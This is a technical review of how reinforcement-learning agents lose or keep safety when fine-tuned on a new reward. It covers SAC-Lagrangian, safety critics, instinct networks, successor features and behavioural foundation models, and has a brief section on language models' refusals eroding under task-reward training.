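Keeping an old skill helps when the new task requires it. This explains why these results seem to conflict with those of Ahn and colleagues, whose robot arms kept too much of their earlier training and learned new tasks only after a reset. Wołczyk and colleagues' agents kept too little, and the four-part task required exactly the skills the arm was losing. In Ahn and colleagues' hard sequence, imitating the old policy did not help, because learning to sweep an object into a hole does not teach an arm to push one around a wall.

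Wołczyk and colleagues warn that their methods can stop an agent from improving if the old policy is poor. Cao and colleagues' results suggest the same. They tried a penalty for moving away from the old weights, and it failed in five of the six tasks in their table above, where the agent had to abandon its old route.

A partial reset can be a reasonable compromise. When Wołczyk and colleagues reset only the last layer of the actor and critic, agents learned more slowly than agents that kept every pre-trained layer. With EWC or behavioural cloning, they still learned faster than agents trained from scratch, so the old features were useful even without the old choice of actions.

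Engineers can check which remedy fits by running the old policy in states that the new task reaches late. In NetHack, the researchers had the expert program play to a chosen level, saved 200 games there and let each agent continue from those saves. The old policy is worth protecting if it does well in such states, but if it does badly there even before fine-tuning, protecting it will probably slow learning.

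The navigation robots needed to keep avoiding hazards but unlearn the habit of driving fast regardless of direction. Both habits affect the same choice of movement, so a penalty for departing from the old policy would preserve both.

Delay does not explain forgetting in the navigation experiments especially well, because the robots met hazards from the first episode, much like the arm that performed its familiar tasks first and forgot nothing. But a robot that already avoids hazards rarely touches one, so it may get too little practice in the states next to hazards, where its old skill matters most.

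## Why safety is lost when the reward changes

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy that is safe in the source task, where pre-training happens, is also safe in the target task if it runs there unchanged. When those conditions hold, any loss of safety must come from updating the policy after the reward changes.

### A guarantee for an unchanged policy

The theorem requires the robot to have the same actions in both tasks, and the cost limit in the source task to be no looser than the one in the target task. It also requires a function Ξ that turns each target state into a source state by removing information, such as the position of the goal, without removing anything that affects future costs. For any policy π that is safe in the source task,

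$$Q^{c,\text{target}}_{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{c,\text{source}}_{\pi}(\Xi(s),a) \le d_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{target}}.$$

The equality means the policy has the same expected future cost in both tasks. The proof considers an agent that takes *T* steps in the source task before moving to the target task, and shows by induction that the expected cost is the same for every *T*. The first inequality holds because the policy is safe in the source task, and the second is the condition on the limits. The argument does not use the reward, so the reward can change in any way.

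As written, the condition on Ξ is too strict for the navigation tasks because it requires two states that differ only in the position of the goal to have the same future cost under every policy. A robot that drives straight at its goal violates this condition, since it will touch more hazards when the goal is behind one than when it is on open floor. The theorem still holds because its conclusion concerns only policies that cannot see the goal, such as the guide. The pre-trained robots had a goal sensor in both phases, so Ξ changes nothing for them. In their case, the theorem implies only that the same policy in the same room has the same expected cost.

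After one update, the robot has a different policy, which would also have the same expected cost in both phases, but nobody has shown that this cost is within the limit. Even if the new policy chooses a different action only once in every 1,000 steps on average, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes will contain at least one changed action. Most of these changes may be harmless, but SAC-Lagrangian leaves little margin for the harmful ones because it lowers the safety weight β whenever predicted cost is below the limit. Pre-training with a stricter limit would create a margin. For example, a robot trained to a limit of 3 could have two more unsafe interactions per episode before it exceeded a target limit of 5.

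Fine-tuning on a new reward is meant to change the agent's trajectories, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the source task may stop providing useful safety information if those trajectories change.

### How old estimates can mislead the actor

SAC-Lagrangian's actor maximises $Q^r - \beta Q^c$ plus the entropy bonus. If engineers copy the policy, both critics and both weights, this objective is the same just after the switch as it was at the end of pre-training, so a fully trained actor would not initially change. The robot could become unsafe when the copied parts adapt at different speeds, or when engineers reset some parts and keep others. The algorithm's equations imply three ways this could happen, though these are inferences rather than observations from the navigation experiments.

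**An inflated reward estimate can outweigh the cost.** In the example below, a robot chooses between a shortcut across a hazard and a detour, with β = 1 and no entropy bonus. The reward critic from pre-training overestimates the value of both routes. The robot is taking the detour, so training corrects the detour's estimate first.

| Stage | Shortcut, $Q^r - \beta Q^c$ | Detour, $Q^r - \beta Q^c$ | Route with the higher score |
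|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 15 − 6 = 9 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Detour |
| Critic has corrected only the detour | 15 − 6 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Shortcut |
| Critic has corrected both routes | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Detour |

The detour is the better choice under both rewards, but during the transition between them the robot crosses the hazard, and must keep crossing it until the critic learns the shortcut's true value. Resetting β to zero while keeping the old $Q^r$ would be worse, because the robot would then prefer the shortcut immediately, by 15 to 12.

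**The cost critic predicts costs under the old policy.** For example, a robot may be five steps from a hazard that the old policy always turns away from in time. The predicted cost of a single step towards the hazard is then close to zero. If the new policy is heading for a goal on the far side, the critic predicts a low cost for each of the early steps, because its predictions assume the robot will follow the old policy after that step and turn away. The predicted cost should rise close to the hazard, but the old policy seldom went there, so the critic's estimates may be poor where they are needed to keep the robot safe.

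The same error also affects β. Yang and colleagues train β by minimising $\beta(d-Q^c)$, so a plain gradient step with step size η changes it by

$$\eta\,(Q^c - d).$$

This update uses the predicted cost, not the number of hazards the robot has touched. If the critic predicts a cost of 4, the limit is 5 and the true cost is 15, the algorithm lowers the penalty for touching hazards even though the robot is far over the limit.

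**The safety weight β suits the old reward.** At the end of pre-training in the table above, the shortcut adds 3 units of reward and 5 units of cost, a gain of 0.6 per unit of cost. A β of 0.6 is just enough to cancel that gain. If cutting through a hazard gains 5 units of reward per unit of cost under the target reward, β has to rise from 0.6 to 5 to cancel it. With a step size of 0.01 and a predicted cost 10 above the limit, each update adds 0.1 to β, so this takes 4.4/0.1 = 44 updates.

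The real number depends on details of the algorithm. Yang and colleagues set β = log(1 + e^θ), which keeps β positive, and update θ instead of β. Their cost critic also discounts future costs, so at γ = 0.99, an excess of 10 unsafe steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode adds only about 1 to the discounted cost.

| How the algorithm updates the safety weight | Updates needed to raise β from 0.6 to 5 |
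|---|---|
| β directly, excess cost of 10 | 44 |
| θ by plain gradient steps, excess cost of 10 | About 65 |
| β directly, excess cost of 1 after discounting | 440 |
| θ with Adam, moving about 0.01 per update | About 520 |

SAC usually makes about one update per step, so even 520 updates would fit into a single episode. An algorithm that updates β once per batch of 20 episodes would need 880 episodes to make 44 updates, during which the robot would exceed the limit by about 8,800 unsafe interactions. A badly set β should therefore cause SAC-Lagrangian only a short burst of unsafe behaviour rather than a lasting loss of safety, unless a stale cost critic delays the rise in β by predicting that the robot is still safe.

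β can be too low even if the target rewards are no larger than the auxiliary ones. At the best safe policy, β measures how much extra return the robot could earn if the cost limit rose by one unit. A robot rewarded for displacement can drive in circles on open floor, so avoiding hazards costs it little and a low β is enough. When a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, avoiding it takes time and reduces the return. If the reward changed in the opposite direction, β would start too high, and the robot would be overcautious near hazards but no less safe.

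Nobody appears to have tested any of these mechanisms directly, by changing the reward of a safe agent and replacing one part at a time. Dong and colleagues compared old and new reward critics on robot arms, but with no safety cost and no change of reward. Training logs could help tell the mechanisms apart:

| Cause | What the logs should show early in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Inflated $Q^r$ | Predicted return far above actual return on routes across hazards |
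| Stale $Q^c$ | Predicted cost below actual cost |
| β too low | Predicted cost accurate and above *d*, with β still rising |

### A safety critic that can veto actions

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by storing what the agent knows about safety in a network that does not have to compete with the reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic to predict failures such as falling over. If $I(s)$ is 1 in a failed state and 0 otherwise, the critic learns

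$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

During fine-tuning, the algorithm samples several actions from the policy, discards those with a predicted risk above a threshold ε, and chooses from the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. A high estimate of future reward can't override the veto, however inflated it is, and the veto doesn't depend on a weight like β. (The method also adds a weighted safety term to the actor's training, but the veto applies whatever that weight is.)

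A safety critic can still go out of date, because its risk estimates also assume a particular policy. Srinivasan and colleagues reduced this problem, probably more than they intended, by using a short horizon. With their usual discount factor of 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in six steps has a predicted risk of about 0.12, which is above their usual threshold of 0.1. If the failure is seven steps away, the predicted risk is about 0.08, so the critic allows the action. The robot's long-term aims affect the next six steps much less than the next hundred. But such a critic can't stop a robot from building up so much speed that it can't brake within six steps.

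Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the veto keeps the risk of failure below the threshold throughout fine-tuning under four assumptions: the critic is exact, a safe action always exists, any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, and the pre-training data cover every state and action that the robot later encounters. A new reward can easily violate the last assumption by sending the robot somewhere new. The researchers did not rely on these assumptions in their experiments.

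The experiments used three simulated tasks: crossing or going around a narrow bridge between two lava pits, running with a four-legged robot called Minitaur, and turning a cube with a five-fingered hand. After pre-training, Minitaur's target speed rose from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second, and the hand had to turn the cube further. Every method received the same pre-training.

With the safety critic, the navigating agent fell into a pit in only 1% of episodes during fine-tuning. Minitaur fell about 5% of the time with the critic, and about three times as often with ordinary SAC, which was pre-trained and fine-tuned without it. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but ordinary SAC performed better by the end. The threshold ε also controlled how much risk the agent took. In a version of the bridge task with noisier movement, the agent went around the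 pits when ε was 0.05 and crossed between them when it was 0.2.

These results show that a separately stored safety critic can make fine-tuning safer, but they don't show that storing it separately is what helped. The SAC agent had no estimate of risk and learned about failures only through the reward it lost when they ended the episode. A better comparison would be a pre-trained SAC-Lagrangian agent with the usual weighted cost critic. The reward changes were also mild, since running slightly faster is close to the original task. The method also copied the policy's weights, so copying weights doesn't always make fine-tuning unsafe.

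The same paper comes closest to testing an outdated cost critic. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the critic became too pessimistic when it learned from the whole training history, because cautious actions in the early data were often followed by a reckless policy's actions and so looked dangerous. They therefore trained it on a smaller store of recent experience. Minitaur agents whose critic continued training earned a much higher reward during fine-tuning than those whose critic did not. In this case, the outdated critic reduced performance by rejecting too many actions. An overly optimistic critic, which would make the robot unsafe, remains untested.

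### A second network that takes over

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, went further and gave the agent a second policy for emergencies. This "instinct" network receives the sensor readings and the action that the main policy has chosen, $a^P$. It produces its own action, $a^I$, and a number *m* between 0 and 1. The robot then carries out

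$$m\,a^P + (1-m)\,a^I.$$

When *m* is 1 the main policy has full control, and when *m* is 0 the instinct does. Values in between let the instinct partly correct an action instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

The researchers first trained a main policy to reach a goal in a room without hazards. They then froze it, added 24 hazards and trained the instinct to prevent collisions. The instinct's reward was higher when it left the main policy in control and the robot moved closer to the goal, so it learned to intervene only near hazards. Finally, they combined the frozen instinct with a new, randomly initialised main policy and trained this policy on a different task, either pressing the correct button out of four or pushing a box to a goal.

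For comparison, Grbic and Risi trained one agent from scratch and pre-trained another to reach the goal among hazards before fine-tuning it. They used Safety Gym, as Yang and colleagues did, which makes the results unusually relevant. On the button task, agents with an instinct had a median of 608 collisions per training run of about 64,500 episodes, or roughly one collision per 106 episodes. The pre-trained agent had more collisions than the agents with an instinct but clearly fewer than the agent trained from scratch. Grbic and Risi show these counts only in plots, so the size of the difference is hard to state exactly.

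The pre-trained agent's result conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding that pre-training did not make robots safer. The auxiliary reward may be one reason, since Grbic and Risi pre-trained their agent to approach a goal, which is much more like approaching a button than driving in circles is. The two groups also handled cost differently. Grbic and Risi subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision and tuned it for each target task (1 for the buttons and 10 for the box), so no safety weight carried over from pre-training. They also used PPO, which does not store old data.

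Pre-training was less reliable on the box task, where the robot had to cross a dense grid of 20 hazards to reach the box. The pre-trained agent still had fewer collisions overall than the agent trained from scratch, but both had large spikes in collisions early in training. The agent with the instinct avoided the hazards almost completely. It moved more cautiously and earned a slightly lower reward on the button task, but its median reward on the box task was similar to the others'.

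The instinct has an advantage over a copied policy because updates on the new reward never change it. It also trained with a policy that ignored hazards, so it saw many dangerous situations and learned to respond to them. However, it can only help if hazards look the same in both tasks, which Grbic and Risi explicitly assume.

### Avoiding what several old rewards rule out

Both methods need a signal that identifies unsafe states. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) instead inferred what to avoid from the Q-functions of several earlier tasks. Driving into a wall is a bad way to reach any goal, so every old Q-function should give it a low value, whereas moving left is bad only if the goal is on the right.

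The method measures how far each action's value falls below the best value in that state, as a fraction of the best value. It averages this shortfall over the old tasks and multiplies the average by a consistency score, which is 1 when the shortfall is the same in every task. If an action has a shortfall of 0.5 in each of four old tasks, the result is 0.5. If another action has a shortfall of 2 in one task and zero in the other three, the average is still 0.5, but the consistency score is about 0.66, so the result is 0.33. At the threshold of 0.35 that the researchers used in a grid world, the method would mark only the first action.

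The method then recovers approximate rewards for the marked actions by reversing the Q-learning update, and trains a separate Q-function, the prior, on them. When the agent wants to explore, it rejects actions that the prior rates below average with a probability ρ, set to 0.95. Karimpanal and colleagues show that this multiplies the chance of an unsafe exploratory action by

$$1-\frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C-U)}{|A|-U},$$

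where |*A*| is the number of actions, *U* is the number that are unsafe and *C* measures how reliably the prior recognises them. With four actions, one of them unsafe, and *C* at 0.9, the chance falls to about 18% of its former value. With *C* at 0.5 it falls only to 68%. The formula covers random exploration alone. It gives no protection when the agent's new Q-function mistakenly rates an unsafe action as the best one.

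In a grid world and an island task with water around the edges, agents with the prior had fewer accidents than most of the alternatives and learned faster. In Safety Gym, with 12 hazards, the prior reduced collisions. PPO-Lagrangian was much safer but learned the task poorly. Unlike the prior, it had direct access to the cost signal. The Safety Gym comparison used only three runs, and none of the experiments included a pre-trained agent fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

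This approach suggests why one auxiliary reward may be a poor source of safety knowledge. A single Q-function doesn't show whether an action has a low value because it is dangerous or because it doesn't suit that particular reward. The consistency score is defined only for two or more old tasks. A separate cost signal, like the one in the navigation tasks, distinguishes these two cases directly, but only if the agent keeps its knowledge of cost intact.

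Stored safety knowledge also depends on the layout of the environment. When Karimpanal and colleagues added or removed some obstacles in the grid world, the old prior was still a useful starting point for learning a new one. But starting from the old prior was slightly worse than starting from scratch when they moved most of the obstacles two cells up and two to the right.

### Changes in the robot's physics

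A real robot rarely moves exactly like its simulated version, so the theorem's assumption that costs carry over unchanged often fails. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) extends the theorem to such cases, using δ for how far the target's physics can differ from the source's. A policy that is safe in the source task under every version of the physics within δ is also safe in the target task, again provided that the policy stays unchanged. When δ is large, the only policies that meet this condition may be ones like standing still, which is safe under almost any physics but doesn't help a robot learn a task.

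To make policies more robust, the researchers disturbed the robot's actions during pre-training, either at random or with an adversary that tried to increase the cost. They tested the policies with the robot's mass and friction each set to eight values between half and one and a half times normal. In the simplest room, a policy trained without disturbances had an average cost of 317 across these 64 combinations, against a limit of 5. With strong random disturbances in training, the average was 0.1 and the worst case was 3.2. In the hardest room, however, the same amount of disturbance raised the average cost from 89 to 168. The researchers trained only one set of policies and warn against drawing conclusions about which amount is best.

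They also used the policies as guides for new agents, as Yang and colleagues did. With a heavy robot on a slippery floor, which seemed to be the hardest physics, an agent with a robust guide was almost completely safe from the first episodes, while an agent with a guide trained by the original method was not. But robustness in the source task did not always carry over. One policy was safe on its own across all the tested physics but was a poor guide in the worst cases. None of the comparisons included a fine-tuned copy of the guide, so they don't show how well copied weights would have worked.

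A safety weight can also be slow to change. Zubia and colleagues used a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the safety weight and 10⁻³ for the critics. With plain gradient steps and an excess cost of 10, raising the weight from 0.6 to 5 would take 880,000 updates. At one update per step, that is 440 of their 2,000-step epochs, and they plot the new agents' training for 500 epochs. The excess cost can be far larger than 10 early in training, which would shorten the delay. But with such a small step size, a weight left over from an old reward could cause harm for much longer than a single episode.

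### Language models trained on a task reward

Language models go through a similar change of objective. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and may then use reinforcement learning to improve their mathematics or programming. The reward in this second phase is often an automatic check of the answer that does not measure safety, and training usually includes no cost critic or safety weight. Instead, a penalty for moving away from the starting model protects the model's earlier behaviour. Similar penalties preserved old skills in the experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues.

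Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analyse when this is enough. They treat each answer as following one of several paths *r*, such as refusing or complying, and let *g*(*r*) be the chance that a path earns the reward. If κ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy for a prompt *x* is

$$p^{*}(r\mid x) = \frac{e^{g(r)/\kappa}\,p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}{\sum_{r'} e^{g(r')/\kappa}\,p_{\text{ref}}(r'\mid x)},$$

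where $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's probabilities. Training makes a path more likely in proportion to $e^{g(r)/\kappa}$. The share of safe answers therefore changes only if safe and unsafe paths earn different rewards on average.

A model that refuses a harmful request 95% of the time will keep doing so if neither refusing nor complying earns a reward. Suppose instead that complying always earned a reward of 1 and refusing earned nothing. With κ at 0.5, the odds of complying would rise by a factor of about 7.4, and refusals would fall to 72%. With κ at 0.1, refusals would fall below 0.1%. The robot's old caution is similarly at risk when crossing a hazard brings it closer to the goal, and much less so when the new reward has nothing to do with hazards.

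The paper also gives a limit on the loss of safety when reward and safety conflict, but it can be too loose to be useful. In the example with κ at 0.5, the limit on the change in the share of refusals is more than 100 percentage points, while the real change is 23. A more serious gap is that the training objective covers only the prompts used in training. A model that trains on mathematics problems is neither rewarded nor penalized for its answers to harmful requests. Training can still change those answers, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers, and the theory does not model this side effect.

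Cho and colleagues tested for side effects on safety by comparing Qwen2.5 language models, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. They used 1,418 prompts from five collections, which covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical dangers and other harmful requests. One automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for harmfulness, and another classified it as harmful or not. They report that reinforcement learning improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety.

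Three of the six models trained with reinforcement learning started from base models that had not been through instruction tuning, the stage at which models usually learn to refuse, so they had little safety training to lose. The other three started from instruction-tuned versions, so they are a better test of whether refusals survive. In their own training runs, Cho and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems and stopped early, so longer training on harder tasks could have a different effect.

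Other researchers have found the opposite. Cho and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one by Kassianik and Karbasi and one by Huang and colleagues, as evidence that safety declines when models optimise a task reward, both with reinforcement learning alone and in combination with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. In a combined procedure, it could therefore cause a loss of safety that appears to come from the new reward. Testing the model after each stage would separate the two effects.

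## What transfers better than copied weights

Engineers can pass on what an agent has learned without copying its weights. They can keep the old policy as a teacher, predictions that don't depend on the reward, or the recorded experience. Each approach discards different parts of the old agent, so comparing their results helps show which parts hinder transfer when the reward changes.

### A frozen guide and a new student

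Yang and colleagues kept their robots within the cost limit in all three rooms, using a guide trained on the same displacement reward that had failed as preparation for fine-tuning. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the guide on displacement and the safety cost in a copy of the room without a goal, then freeze it.
2. Create a student with new networks, new values of α and β, and an empty replay buffer.
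3. Let the student act at the start of each episode. After the first unsafe step, let the guide act until the episode ends.
4. Train the student with SAC-Lagrangian on the target reward plus a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to choose.

The student's reward is

$$r^{\text{tgt}}(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid \Xi(s)),$$

where Ξ removes the goal sensor's readings, which the guide never had. Suppose the guide would choose one action half the time and another 1% of the time. With β at 1, choosing the unlikely action costs the student 3.9 units of reward compared with the likely one. With β at 0.1, it costs only 0.39. SAC-Lagrangian raises β while the predicted cost is over the limit, so an unsafe student imitates the guide more closely, and the bonus shrinks as the student becomes safe.

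The guide's actions can differ greatly from the student's, which can make the critics' training unstable. The method therefore stores the guide's and student's steps separately and draws a quarter of the training data from the guide's. It also weights each guide step by how likely the student was to take the same action, relative to the guide, and keeps this weight between 0.1 and 2.

Yang and colleagues tested variations of the method in the static room. They show the results as curves:

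| Variation | Safety during training | Student's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Guide trained without the displacement reward | Safe | Takes longer to reach a high return |
| Fixed weight on the imitation bonus | No clear effect | Return improves more slowly |
| Weight that falls on a fixed schedule | No clear effect | Return improves more slowly |
| Only the guide collects data | Safe | Does not become both safe and optimal |
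| Only the student collects data | Over the limit early on | Becomes safe, much like the full method |

When only the student collected data, it was unsafe early in training despite the imitation bonus, so the early safety must have come largely from the guide taking over. This complicates the comparison with the pre-trained agents, which had no guide. A fine-tuned SAC-Lagrangian agent might also have stayed within the limit if a frozen copy of its old policy had taken over after each first mistake. Yang and colleagues did not test that, or a student without any imitation bonus.

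The timing of the takeover also mattered. In another version, the guide acted most of the time at first, then gradually less on a fixed schedule. That version failed to keep training safe in the two harder rooms, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it collected too little of the student's own experience early on. A rival method, Expert Guided Policy Optimization, used an expert trained on the target task. Training was safe, but the agent did not learn a policy that was safe without the expert. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an imitation bonus, although the method also differs from theirs in other ways.

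The student inherits no weights, critics or stored data, so it avoids a stale $Q^r$, legacy features and lost plasticity. Its success is therefore consistent with all three explanations but can't distinguish between them. Iterated Relearning and Reset and Distill can't distinguish between them either, because they also pass on behaviour through imitation and discard the weights. The student's success does suggest that the old behaviour was not harmful in itself, at least when its influence could fade.

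The guide takes over only after an unsafe step, which is too late if a single collision would wreck the robot. The guide also needs the hazards and their costs to stay the same.

Yang and colleagues don't count the guide's own training in their comparisons. If a guide took 2 million interactions to train and saved each student 400,000, the savings would equal the guide's training after five tasks. An engineer may still choose to train a guide for a single task, because the guide makes its mistakes in a simulator.

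### Keeping predictions and changing the reward

The successor features of Barreto and colleagues keep more of the old agent than its behaviour. They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as the distance moved, the progress towards a goal and the number of hazards touched. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r = \phi \cdot \mathbf{w}$, then

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi_t\Big]\cdot \mathbf{w} = \psi_\pi(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{w}.$$

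The successor features $\psi_\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature. They depend on the policy and the physics but not on the weights **w**. When the reward changes, the agent has to learn only the new weights, which it can fit to the rewards it receives.

For example, suppose a robot has learned to drive in circles with steps of length 1, and γ is 0.99. The table shows its predictions for two first steps, assuming that it then goes back to circling:

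| First step | Total distance | Total progress | Q-value when distance pays | Q-value when progress pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full step away from the goal | 100 | About −1 | 100 | About −1 |
| Half step towards the goal | 99.5 | About 0.5 | 99.5 | About 0.5 |

An ordinary reward critic would have learned only the two distance totals, so it would rank the wrong step higher until further training corrected it. With successor features, the robot chooses the right step as soon as it has the new weights. It repeats the comparison after every step, so it keeps approaching the goal.

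If the agent has several old policies, it can choose among them at every step by a rule called generalised policy improvement:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi_{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{w}.$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best of the old ones, apart from a loss of at most 2ε/(1−γ), where ε is the largest error in the estimated Q-values. The new policy can be better than all the old ones because it can follow different old policies in different states.

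The method was first tested in four simulated rooms, where an agent had to collect good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal. The values of the three types of object changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. Its average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In a second experiment, a robot arm practised reaching 4 of 12 targets, and its performance improved on the other 8 as well.

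These results support the stale $Q^r$ explanation more specifically than the guide's success does, because the agent keeps its old policies and much of what its critics learned, and replaces only the part that depends on the reward. But the comparison methods also lacked generalised policy improvement, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding old reward estimates.

Successor features can fail in several ways:

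- **The features may not capture the new reward.** A robot that has learned to predict only distance has no prediction of progress to reweight. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly, but the agent still needs features that approximate them.
- **The old policies may never do what the new task requires.** Suppose a robot has to pick up a key and then open a door, and no old policy ever opens doors. Every old policy then predicts no reward after picking up the key, so the robot has no reason to pick it up.
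- **The new reward may be too different from the old ones.** The guaranteed limit on the loss grows with the gap between the new reward weights and the closest old ones. As with reusing a single old policy, the limit is too loose to guarantee anything when the reward changes from distance to progress.

### Adding the cost of hazards

Successor features can predict hazards as well as rewards. If the number of hazards touched is one of the features, its expected total is the cost critic $Q^c$, and giving it a weight of −β produces the same trade-off as in SAC-Lagrangian. In this invented example, a robot has one fast and one cautious old policy:

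| First action | Policy followed afterwards | Predicted progress | Predicted hazard contacts | Score with β = 0.2 | Score with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Fast | 10 | 6 | 8.8 | 4 |
| Detour | Fast | 7 | 3 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Shortcut | Cautious | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Detour | Cautious | 8 | 1 | 7.8 | 7 |

The robot takes the shortcut when β is below 0.4 and the detour when β is higher. The networks don't have to change, but the robot needs a suitable β for the new task.

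In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate this weight for the target task using a version of generalised policy improvement for constrained problems. They report that their agents visited unsafe states less often in simulation and outperformed other leading methods when safety constraints were taken into account.

This approach addresses two possible causes of lost safety, because the agent drops its old reward estimates and finds a new β. Like a separate safety critic, it also keeps knowledge of hazards apart from knowledge of the reward. However, the agent still predicts contacts as if it will follow an old policy after the first action, so the predictions can be wrong if it keeps switching policies.

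### Agents that accept any reward

Zero-shot reinforcement learning extends successor features to a family of policies. The agent, often called a behavioural foundation model, first trains on experience without task rewards. It learns features $\phi(s)$ of each state and, for each task vector $z$, a policy $\pi_z$ trained to maximise the reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$. To set a new task, an engineer labels a sample of states with the new reward and uses least squares to find the task vector that best reproduces the labels.

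This step can lose important details. Suppose the only two features show whether a robot is in the left or right half of a room, and the reward is 1 in a corner that covers a tenth of the right half and 0 elsewhere. If the sample covers the room evenly, least squares gives a task vector of (0, 0.1). A robot following this vector would go to the right half, but not necessarily to the corner.

Some loss is unavoidable. Forward-backward representations are a popular way to build these agents, and Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact version needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a grid of 100 cells with four moves. With fewer dimensions, the predicted Q-values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

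These agents have no single old reward to unlearn, so if fine-tuning them still causes an early drop in performance, the original explanation, an outdated reward, can't be the only cause of such drops. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) compares fine-tuning the whole policy network, which can have millions of weights, with fine-tuning only the task vector, which has at most a few hundred numbers. The comparison covers four kinds of agent and 64 tasks, 45 of them for a simulated humanoid.

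| What changed | How the agent judged its actions | Early drop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy network | New critic | Large, and the humanoid lost its skills within a few steps |
| Task vector only (ReLA) | Old predictions plus a small correction network | Smaller, mostly in one navigation domain, and none for the humanoid |
| Task vector only (LoLA) | Actual rewards over 50 to 250 steps, plus old predictions for the rest | None on average |

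Updating the whole network still caused a drop, even with no old task reward and a new critic. So fine-tuning can damage a policy without a stale $Q^r$. A new critic can cause the damage, as in *PIRLNav*. Letting the old policy collect 5,000 steps before training began did not prevent the drop.

Old predictions were useful in many of these experiments. ReLA splits the Q-function for the new reward *r* into two parts:

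$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \psi(s,a,z)\cdot z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\phi\cdot z_r}(s,a).$$

The first part is the old prediction, reweighted by the task vector $z_r$ from the least-squares fit. The second is the value of the part of the reward that the features miss, which a small new network learns. Adding the old predictions helped in the simpler domains but not with the humanoid. It also sped up recovery when the researchers updated the whole policy. This suggests that engineers can keep some of what an old critic learned, as long as they can separate its predictions from the old reward.

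LoLA improved on the original policies by about 10% in the simpler domains and 40% with the humanoid after 20 episodes. But it has to reset the simulator to chosen states to compare several task vectors from the same starting point, which is rarely possible with a real robot. Both methods can learn only behaviour that at least one of the frozen policies can produce, and none of the experiments had a separate safety cost.

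Other attempts to fine-tune these agents had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues simplified forward-backward training by learning predictions for one fixed policy and then improving on it once. Their agents performed 24% better on average before any fine-tuning, and they report that the policies were an efficient starting point for ordinary fine-tuning. But when *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) tested online fine-tuning with a simulated walker, performance never rose above its starting level. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an online test that allowed 500,000 steps of interaction, so the lack of improvement was probably not mainly due to a short training budget.

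Much of the recent work leaves the networks frozen and looks for a better task vector:

- *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) chooses which experience to collect, and identifies new tasks in a handful of episodes.
- *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) avoids task vectors that look good only because the agent overrates behaviour missing from its data.
- *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) corrects the least-squares task vector without any new interaction.
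- *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* favours task vectors that promise either a high return or information about unfamiliar features, but its tests used only a nine-by-nine grid.

Freezing the networks prevents forgetting, but it doesn't make a new task vector safe. A robot that tries several vectors on a hazardous floor could still choose a dangerous policy.

### Keeping the data and training a new network

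Recorded experience can be more flexible than learned features. If an agent has recorded where each action leads from every state, it can work out a good policy for any reward. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved a version of this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). With *S* states and *A* actions, their algorithm needs roughly $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ exploratory episodes, multiplied by a factor that depends on episode length. It can then find a policy within ε of the best for any number of rewards, without collecting more data.

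The data needed grows quickly with the size of the task. The term $S^2A$ is 40,000 for a grid of 100 cells with four moves, and 400 million for a grid of 10,000 cells. Yang and colleagues note that the few extensions to safety constraints cover only tabular and linear problems, so this theory offers no guarantee for neural networks in Safety Gym.

Engineers can store exploratory data, calculate the target reward for every recorded step and train a new agent on the relabeled data. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this with simulated robots in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022). They found that ordinary off-policy algorithms could match or outperform algorithms designed for fixed datasets when the data was varied enough.

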